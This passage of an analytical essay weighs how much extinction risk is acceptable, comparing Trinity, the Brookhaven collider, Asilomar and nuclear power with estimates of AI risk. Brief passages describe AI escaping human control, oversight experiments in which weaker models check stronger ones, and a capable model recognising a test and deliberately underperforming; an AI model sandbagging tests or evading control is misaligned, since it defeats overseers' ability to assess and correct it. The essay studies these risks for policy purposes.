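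According to Kent, several people who helped make policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a similar argument, the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years and might wipe out humanity. Under this test, an experiment is acceptable if its own risk of extinction is below about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years anyway, but that this would not justify an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year, even though those deaths would barely add to the total.

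Whether the reasons for taking a past risk also apply to a new one depends on how many people could die, what those people stand to gain, whether they agreed to the risk, and how often it will be repeated.

### Counting expected deaths

The simplest way to allow for scale is to multiply the probability of disaster by the number of people it would kill.

| Gamble | Probability | People exposed | Expected deaths |
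|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a crew of three | 2% | 3 | 0.06 |
| Ignition in 1945, at Compton's limit | 3 in a million | 2.3 billion | About 7,000 |
| Brookhaven's collider, at the supernova limit | 2 in 100 million | 6 billion | 120 |
| Brookhaven's collider, at the weakest Moon limit | 1 in 100,000 | 6 billion | 60,000 |
| Human extinction today | 2% | 8 billion | 160 million |

By this measure, a 2% chance of extinction today is about 23,000 times as bad as the risk Compton would reportedly have accepted.

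Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's review of the collider, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. A probability of 2 in 100 million sounds trivial, since it is roughly a typical American's annual chance of dying in a shark attack. Kent defends the multiplication with two principles. People normally prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why they buy insurance, and the deaths of many people together are at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. It follows that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent doubts that any government would have approved the collider on those terms.

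Calculations of expected deaths become harder to trust as the probabilities shrink. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. He puts that chance above 10⁻³⁰, yet nobody stays at home because of it. He compares such calculations to Pascal's Wager, in which a small chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. A one in a million chance of extinction today amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he would take very seriously, but he would not forbid a project because of that number alone. Doubt about the method is reasonable at one in a million and overwhelming at 10⁻³⁰, but it does not help to defend a 2% risk, which is far larger than many risks that people insure against.

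The table counts only people alive at the time. AI Impacts cites estimates of between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴ future people, which would raise the 7,000 expected deaths at Compton's limit to between 30 million and 3 × 10⁴⁸. This range is too wide to be useful as a measurement, but even at its low end, extinction is far worse than the table suggests. The loss of a crew, by contrast, leaves the future of humanity almost unchanged.

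Kent suggests that people can find out how much they care about future lives by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Anyone who says yes is giving great weight to future lives, because the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same. He admits that it is hard to say who suffers the loss if those people never exist. Häggström has come to see future lives as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, since a danger to everyone now alive is reason enough to act.

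### What the gamble could win

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That was a strong reason to start work, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test. Anyone who treats the test as a precedent has to justify it by the war against Japan, or by the advantages of having the bomb afterwards, and then show that the new project offers something comparable.

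Refusing a technology can also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people are not safe if they forgo superintelligence, since about 170,000 of them already die every day.

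In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The model also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds safety research that gradually lowers the risk, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. He deliberately counts only people who already exist.

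Häggström attacks that restriction in *Full speed ahead!*. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He is guessing what other people want, but so must anyone who uses Bostrom's 97% to guide policy.

In the best-known defence of a 2% risk, the benefit is knowledge. Scott Aaronson's February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction or irreversible collapse) they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson admits that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

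Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, explains this mainly by curiosity and wonder. He would like to know the true quantum theory of gravity, what came before the Big Bang and how consciousness works. Elsewhere in the post he hopes that AI might help with climate change, war and other crises, but he doesn't mention them when he defines the parameter. He therefore accepts the 2% risk in exchange for a very large benefit, and his reasoning doesn't support taking the same risk for a better office assistant.

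Some readers mistook the figure for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he corrected them, but then gave an estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would be a central cause of human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to be central to saving humanity, and favoured continuing "with extreme caution". That December, in *On being wrong about AI*, he jokingly described his method as taking the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might, which comes to 2.2%. This estimate covers only the classic scenario of an AI that kills everyone in pursuit of some alien goal. He gives a much higher probability to a catastrophe in which AI plays some part.

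The hope that AI will prevent other disasters is a better reason than curiosity for accepting a risk of extinction, because the risk and the benefit can then both be measured as chances of survival. Suppose, for illustration, that other dangers have a 10% chance of ending humanity this century, that AI would halve that chance, and that AI itself has a chance *x* of ending humanity. Building AI improves the odds of survival if (1 − *x*) × 0.95 is more than 0.90, which means *x* must be below about 5.3%. But waiting would be better if it reduced *x* by more than it increased the other dangers.

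### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculated how much risk of extinction might be worth taking for economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone, which he sets at 1% or 2%, values he calls "completely made up". Society chooses how many years to run the AI.

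Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For an average American today, Jones puts it at about six. As people grow richer they have more to lose, so the multiple rises, and at a 1% yearly risk they should stop when it reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they are. If γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however much money they have. With a 1% yearly risk, the best choices are as follows.

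| γ | Years of running the AI | Increase in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice in every row is not to run the AI at all, because six times 2% is 12%, which is more than the growth.

In another version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once. With γ at 3, it should accept a risk of at most 1.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 2.6% even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight. But if AI also halved death rates, so that people lived to 200 instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 26.5%, because in the model extra money loses its value and longer lives do not. Giving the future more weight lowers the limit for infinite wealth to 0.9% without the longer lives and raises it to 91% with them.

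A respectable economic model can therefore produce a limit of a few per cent, but it can also produce almost any other limit. Jones says he isn't trying to give an exact answer. His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would consider it worse, which could lower the limits. The model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it.

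Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, considers that possibility. He estimates that avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce the risk from AI is justified even if future generations are given no weight. A risk that is worth taking when the only alternative is to give up the technology may therefore not be worth taking when people could pay to reduce it.

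### Who agreed to it

Bostrom's surgical patient can refuse the operation, and astronauts can refuse to fly. People exposed to nuclear tests had much less choice. The fallout from Castle Bravo reached American servicemen who were there under orders and the people of Rongelap, who were living on their island. The army gave no warning to families near the Trinity site, because the test was secret.

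Secrecy also kept the public from hearing about atmospheric ignition for many years. AI Impacts thinks that a fairly small number of scientists and officials assessed the danger and decided how to respond. One of the scientists complained that the question had got into a document sent to Washington, where every so often someone would notice it and ask about it again. These officials were at least asking, but they could not consent for the rest of the world. Anyone who cites Trinity as permission also has to defend this secrecy or explain why the new project will not be secret.

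Doctors need a patient's informed consent, and Häggström asks in his 2025 paper whether the builders of advanced AI need the same from everyone they put at risk, since gambling with a person's life without asking seems immoral at first sight. Such a requirement would give everyone a veto, because consent in the medical sense includes the right to refuse, and a project that affects the whole world cannot go ahead for some people and not for others. If only one person in a million used the veto, a project affecting eight billion people would face 8,000 vetoes. Häggström concludes that the rule would in effect prohibit all projects that affect many people, and would stop the technological progress that has made societies rich. He cites Hansson's view that anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because individuals could no longer opt out.

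Häggström therefore gives up the medical model but still asks for democratic consent. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and says that neither condition is met now. In his reply to Bostrom, he proposes a more definite standard, the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

Aaronson asks in return who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, cars or the internet, and by what right anyone would now take AI away. Nobody held a world vote on the printing press, but printing could not have killed everyone at once, and societies had centuries to regulate what they disliked about it. The case for asking people first is much stronger when a mistake would leave nobody to correct it.

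Majority consent also has problems. A majority can vote to risk the lives of a minority that objects, and children and future generations have no vote. Stopping a technology also affects people who have not agreed, including patients who might otherwise have lived long enough for a cure. These problems are reasons to argue about what kind of vote is fair, but they are poor reasons for letting a company decide alone.

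### Taking the same risk again

Someone who accepts a 2% risk because an earlier generation did has no obvious reason to stop after one decision. Each safe outcome becomes another precedent. If every decision carries an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 35 decisions is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 50.7%

At 5% each, a disaster becomes more likely than not after 14 decisions, and at Compton's three in a million after about 231,000.

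If the risks are independent, the next decision still carries a 2% risk no matter how many earlier ones ended well. This is roughly true of rocket launches as long as nobody changes the rocket. The risks would not be independent if the 2% came from doubt about a single fact, such as whether a 20-kiloton bomb can ignite the air. One safe test would then settle the question, and the total risk of 35 identical tests would still be 2%. At the other extreme, if at most one of the 35 decisions could fail, the risks would add up to 70%.

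New AI models fall somewhere in between. They share methods, so one safe release is some evidence about the next, but each model can do things that earlier ones could not. A developer who claims that the risks do not accumulate would need to show that they all come from the same doubt and that past releases have resolved it.

Setting a limit on the total risk of the series avoids part of the problem. To keep the total for 35 independent decisions at 2%, each could carry a risk of at most 0.058%, or about 1 in 1,700. Competing companies would have to share the 2% limit, because a disaster caused by one would also kill the others' customers.

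### Kent's far stricter limits

Kent began his criticism of the collider reports by pointing out that physicists had called their risk limits safe without saying how small a risk of destroying the Earth ought to be. He looked for an answer in existing rules for smaller dangers.

Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted the operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. Kent takes a typical accident of this kind to kill about five people. If a one in a million chance of killing five people is the most that society should accept, then the equivalent chance of killing six billion is

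10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Kent then counts future generations equally, which lowers his limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ of them, ten million times as many as are alive at once. Even without future generations, a single 2% risk is 20 trillion times Kent's yearly limit.

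Kent accepts in part the objection that his argument ignores benefits. A physics experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But he argues that a benefit can only justify a risk, not make it negligible, and the collider's defenders had claimed that the risk was negligible. He adds that people who would refuse to run the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people have already taken its benefits into account.

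Others told Kent that such limits would halt research, and perhaps ordinary life. He replied that nobody had shown this, and that Brookhaven could have lowered its own limits considerably with more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments. Another objection was that people care about more than survival and happily take risks for pleasure. Kent agreed, but thought that saving lives was the most widely shared value, and so the best basis for a public rule.

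His derivation is also an argument from precedent, since he infers what people should accept from what a regulator has accepted before. The Board's rule is a better precedent than Trinity, because a public body set it in advance and for repeated use, and Kent adjusts it for the number of people at risk. But a waste site might realistically meet a limit of one in a million, while nobody may be able to show that an experiment meets a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. If a safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻¹² to meet that limit. Kent calls even a one in a million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the Earth is at stake. Taken literally, his limits would probably forbid any experiment for which somebody had described a believable way it could end the world.

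His advice about procedure is easier to follow. He wants governments to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and to include experts with no stake in the experiment when they debate whether it meets those limits. NASA has at least set limits in advance on the risk of losing an Artemis crew. For human extinction, AI Impacts found only limits suggested by individual scientists or small groups, ranging from Aaronson's 2% to Kent's 10⁻²² a year.

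## How the precedents are used in arguments about AI

Most of the limits scientists have proposed for extinction risk are far below current estimates of the danger from AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports that Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is over 33,000 times Compton's three in a million.

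Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, explains that Hubinger considered the current risk low and that his 10% figure was for a future without proper safeguards. The figure shows how much the safeguards would have to achieve, but a project with good ones would carry a lower risk.

That month, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates of "p(doom)", a loose term that can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The table also includes Hubinger's and Irving's figures and the survey result that AI Impacts cited in 2023.

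| Who | Estimate | Harm | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Death of all humans within ten years | September 2026 |
| Irving, AI safety researcher | About 50% | Death of everyone | 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom" | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | About 20% | "Doom" | September 2026 |
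| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | September 2026 |
| Median AI researcher in a survey | 5–10% | A catastrophe such as human extinction | December 2023 |

Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, calls any such number a wild guess, but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton agrees that the numbers are guesses and says that people who give them, presumably including himself, are reporting a gut feeling. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that experts ranged from considering it implausible that people will lose control of AI to considering it likely.

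These numbers are personal estimates, so agreement among several well-known people on 10 to 20% is weaker evidence than agreement among several laboratories measuring the same quantity. But the disagreement isn't reassuring. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that LeCun is right and the danger is practically zero, and a 10% chance that Hinton's lower figure of 10% is right. Their estimate should be about 1%, still more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

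### Five cases and their limits

In December 2023 AI Impacts compared AI with four earlier cases in which scientists asked whether their work could cause a global disaster: atmospheric ignition, recombinant DNA, the Brookhaven collider and Active SETI. Active SETI is the practice of sending messages to any civilisations on other planets, which some people fear could attract a hostile one.

All the acceptable limits on extinction risk that the paper found were below the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10%, and only Aaronson's, at 2%, was close. A 5% risk is about 17,000 times Compton's limit of 3 in a million, and 2.5 million times the 2 in 100 million that CERN's physicists called safe.

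This is a strong reply to anyone who cites Trinity to justify taking such risks, but the limits are weaker evidence than they seem of how much risk scientists will tolerate. The CERN physicists named their figure after calculating it, so it shows how low they could prove the collider's risk to be, and they might have accepted a higher one. Compton's limit, if Buck reported it correctly, was also one that his project met, and people seldom announce a limit that their own work fails.

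The comparison is more useful for showing what scientists did when they couldn't calculate the risk. Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments even though they disagreed about the danger. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California let most of the work resume under strict guidelines but ruled out experiments with highly pathogenic organisms or toxic genes. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants. The rules gradually loosened as researchers gained experience.

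The dispute over Active SETI, the sending of messages to other civilisations, produced no agreement. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a body representing humanity should decide whether to send them, but nobody adopted it. Supporters of sending messages argued that other civilisations could probably detect the Earth's ordinary radio signals anyway. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders, including Musk, asked for a worldwide discussion before any more messages were sent, but another was sent in 2017.

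Asilomar is the best precedent for people who want a pause in AI development, because the biologists' pause was short and they relaxed the rules as they learned more. Prominent AI researchers asked for a moratorium in 2023, but AI Impacts had seen no sign of one by the end of that year. Many of the biologists depended on the same public funder, which could enforce the rules, whereas AI companies raise their own money and compete for customers.

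### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark, who estimated the rate of doomsday catastrophes with Bostrom in 2005, wants AI companies to follow what he takes to be Compton's example. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three of his students at MIT, defines the Compton constant as the probability that superintelligent AI will escape human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

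That figure applies only if somebody builds such an AI, so it is not a forecast for today's systems. The numbers in the published paper are less dramatic. Tegmark and his students had AI models play simple games, such as a debate, and estimated that weaker models would keep a considerably stronger one in check between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. They did not estimate the constant itself, leaving that to more realistic tests.

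Tegmark's proposal doesn't depend on the 90% figure. He says companies must calculate a percentage rather than just "feel good about it", and he thinks a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules. Outsiders could also criticize a published calculation, as Feynman criticized NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

Compton probably never calculated such a probability, and Tegmark and his students themselves call the story apocryphal. They also give his figure as 3 in 100,000, which is ten times what Buck reported and 90 times the one in three million in The Guardian.

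A company that took the proposal literally might turn guesses into a precise percentage. The Manhattan Project's physicists used a better method. They made the worst assumption at each uncertain step of their calculation and still found that the air would not burn. Asking AI companies for an argument of that kind would follow the precedent more closely.

### Looking for a worst case

Whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere was a single physical question, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could write equations for the two rates that decided it. Nobody has comparable equations for whether an AI system will turn against people. AI Impacts notes that the theory of intelligence has no foundation as solid as nuclear physics, and that no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025),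 which Tegmark wrote with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and researchers from several AI companies, treats the disagreement among experts as a reason to develop better ways to assess the risk.

The worst-case argument has a rough equivalent for current AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* says that people would lose control of an AI only if it had the capabilities to undermine human control and used them. Someone who can't predict how a system will behave can assume the worst and ask only whether it is capable of doing the damage. The Singapore Consensus judged in 2025 that AI capabilities were still insufficient, and Axios reports that the 2026 edition of the safety report reached the same conclusion about the systems of its time.

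But this argument stops applying whenever developers build a more capable system. AI developers can't measure how far they are from danger the way a bomb designer could in 1946, when calculations showed that igniting the air would take something like a hundred million Trinity bombs and that no planned weapon came close.

Häggström sees a parallel between LA-602 and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, but added that further research was needed to characterise the risks fully. Häggström finds this eerily similar to the call for more work in the last sentence of LA-602. In both cases, he says, experts put their doubts in writing and the project went ahead.

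LA-602 came after Trinity, so part of the parallel fails. The doubts also differed in kind. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had found a very large margin of safety and worried that their theory might be incomplete. OpenAI had tested one model and found that it probably fell short. That is a much weaker basis for confidence, so if anything the comparison makes the physicists look careful.

Häggström's case against relying on tests is stronger than his historical parallel. He accepts that tests before release have worked so far, in that no released model has caused a society-wide disaster, but he thinks this is mainly because the models have not been capable enough. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. The physicists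 who studied atmospheric ignition never had to consider this, because nitrogen nuclei behave the same way whether or not anybody is measuring them.

### When to take a danger seriously

The philosopher Huw Price uses Challenger rather than Trinity to argue for caution. His 2023 essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote it after *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on harms that AI was already causing.

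Price supports the principle with two everyday examples in which the burden of proof depends on which mistake would do more harm. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. When the danger is to everybody alive, Price puts a very heavy burden on anyone who wants to dismiss it, even an expert. LeCun, for example, would need to be extremely sure that his critics are wrong.

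The Challenger launch shows what can happen when managers put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, had predicted a catastrophe in a memo six months before the shuttle's last flight. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Price admits the comparison with AI is imperfect. Boisjoly was warning about the next day's launch of a machine he had helped to design, whereas researchers who fear superintelligence are warning about systems nobody has built. NASA also had an established procedure for hearing the engineers' objections, although that procedure failed.

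The principle is hard to dispute as a rule about which dangers deserve attention. It does not show that anyone should stop building AI, because a danger can deserve serious investigation and still turn out to be small, as the danger that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere did.

Price goes further and suggests a limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that could wipe out the species. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and offers this rate as a very crude upper limit. It is about 30 times stricter than Compton's limit and a million times below Hubinger's estimate. But the aviation figure is a frequency per flight, which comes from counting tens of millions of flights a year, and Price doesn't say whether the limit for AI applies to each model, each year or the whole technology. Until someone finds a way to calculate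 the risk from AI, no developer could show that a powerful system met the limit, so in practice it would work as a ban.

### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

People who oppose a halt also have a precedent in society's restriction of nuclear power. In February 2023 Aaronson wrote that he thinks constantly about the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They were certain that they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In his view, they made nuclear plants so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause the climate crisis.

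This is a better argument than pointing out that the Trinity test did no harm, because it doesn't treat survival as proof of safety. It shows that refusing a technology is also risky, and that people who demand caution can be sincere, confident and badly wrong. Anyone who wants to stop AI has to consider the diseases it might cure and the wars it might prevent.

High financing costs and changes in electricity markets also held back nuclear power, so the activists may deserve only part of the blame. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that many of the activists expected oil to run out soon and could hardly have foreseen how much of it the world would go on burning. Aaronson himself adds that if global warming turned out to be all that prevented another ice age, the activists would have saved civilisation. He takes the story as a reason to distrust detailed predictions about AI, whether hopeful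 or frightening.

The bigger difficulty is that both possible mistakes about nuclear power were limited and could be corrected, whereas nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction. Chernobyl was a disaster, but people survived to redesign reactors. Building too little nuclear power has made climate change worse, but countries can still build reactors now.

Scott Alexander, who told the story of the patient and the rising doses, answered Aaronson's example in 2023 with a rule from gambling. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of their money gamblers should stake on a series of favourable bets. If a bet pays even money and the gambler wins with probability *p*, the best share to stake each time is

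*f* = 2*p* − 1

With a 60% chance of winning, that is 20%. Staking everything produces a higher average, which grows by 20% a round and reaches about 6.2 times the starting sum after ten rounds. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 times the starting sum. In the other 99.4% of cases, the gambler has nothing. Someone who stakes 20% each round never goes broke and can expect the money to grow by about 2% a round over the long run.

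Alexander agrees with Aaronson that fighting nuclear power was a mistake and that technology in general has been an excellent bet. But he thinks nobody should ever stake everything, even on an excellent bet, and that building something that could destroy the world risks everything. With a new fuel or medicine, people can lose badly and still have enough left for the next bet.

The argument from Kelly's formula explains very well why the record of nuclear power may be a poor guide to AI, but it is too strict to use as a rule for decisions. The formula maximises the average logarithm of a gambler's money, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything, however tiny, outweighs any possible gain. People would still have to choose a threshold below which they ignore the risk.

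Kelly's rule also assumes that the gambler can keep the money by not playing. Humanity can't be sure of that, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy it even without AI. A developer might describe AI as a long series of small bets, each a little larger than the last. That fits Kelly's advice as long as people could survive losing any one of them, but the series might include a system powerful enough to kill everyone before its developers realised how powerful it was.

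### No technology has ended the world

A simpler argument is that people have feared many technologies, and none has destroyed humanity. Aaronson made a careful version of this argument three months after ChatGPT launched. A hundred million people had signed up, and as far as he knew it had killed nobody. He asked whether curiosity should outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001% of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also worried that if researchers called every rude or mistaken answer a dangerous failure, the public would soon stop listening.

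The size of the record depends on what one counts. If history contains 10,000 notable inventions and none has ended the world, the rule of three puts the risk from the next one below 0.03%. But most inventions could never have killed everybody, so their safety provides no information about superintelligence. If one counts only the four earlier cases that AI Impacts found, in which scientists seriously considered a global disaster, the same method gives an upper limit of 53%. Even that limit assumes all four ended safely, though one was a message sent to another star that may not have arrived yet. The argument can therefore make AI look almost perfectly safe or provide almost no information about its risk, depending on which cases one counts, and the record can't settle that choice.

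Some people inside the industry reject the comparison altogether. Axios quotes Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". If they are right, the record of earlier inventions is a poor guide to AI, and so is the Trinity test, which means that people who want caution can't rely much on the precedents either.

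Aaronson identifies where his own argument stops working. If AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy the world, he writes, then in important respects it is like every other technology, from stone tools to computers. If it does become that powerful, he expects it to be extremely impressive at some earlier stage, which would give people an opportunity they may use or waste. That is a reason to watch for the transition, but it doesn't show that people would have time to react. By then, a record of harmless chatbots would mostly be evidence about weaker systems.

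### If a rival will build it anyway

The Manhattan Project was a race against Germany, and AI companies often say they are racing each other and China. The strongest form of the argument for continuing is that if a careful developer stops, a less careful one will finish first, so stopping makes a disaster more likely.

Whether this is true depends on three numbers. Let *x* be the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer goes ahead, *r* the chance if a rival builds the technology instead, and *q* the chance that the rival succeeds after the careful developer has stopped. If only the first system to be built matters, going ahead lowers the total risk only when

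*x* < *q* × *r*

Suppose, for illustration, that *x* is 10% and *r* is 15%. If the rival is certain to succeed, the careful developer should go ahead. If the rival has only an even chance, stopping reduces the risk to 7.5%. So the possibility that someone else might build it doesn't by itself justify going ahead. The developer also has to be safer than the rival by a sufficient margin, and every competitor is inclined to believe it is. The calculation ignores the way a race makes everyone hurry, which raises both *x* and *r*.

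Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, used Trinity to make the opposite point in a comment on a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Zhao thought that American companies could agree to slow down but that a race with China was a greater threat. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project went ahead with its test even though its scientists thought the explosion might burn the atmosphere, and that countries under similar pressure may take terrible risks with AI.

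One critic objected that this gets the history wrong, because the physicists had investigated ignition and found that it would not happen. The critic is right that the popular picture, in which they set off the bomb without knowing whether everyone would die, comes more from drama than from the documents. But the critic's main evidence is LA-602, which was written thirteen months after the test and can't show what the physicists had established before it, and Compton seems to have been less certain than Bethe. It would be fairer to say that the people who understood the physics best thought there was no danger, and that their superiors had to trust them.

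The Manhattan Project's response to Germany is better evidence for Zhao's fear of a race than the story about ignition. The scientists feared a German bomb that was never close to completion and kept working after Germany had surrendered, which shows that a race can begin because of a mistake about a rival and continue after the rival has dropped out.

Nuclear history also includes some restraint. Aaronson points out that nuclear explosives could have had civilian uses, such as redirecting rivers, but that countries decided in the 1960s, through steps such as the test ban treaty, not to normalise their use. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that treaty in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, so bitter rivals can agree to give up something they both want. They could easily detect atmospheric explosions from abroad, but governments that wanted a similar agreement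 on AI would have to find out what was happening inside each other's data centres.
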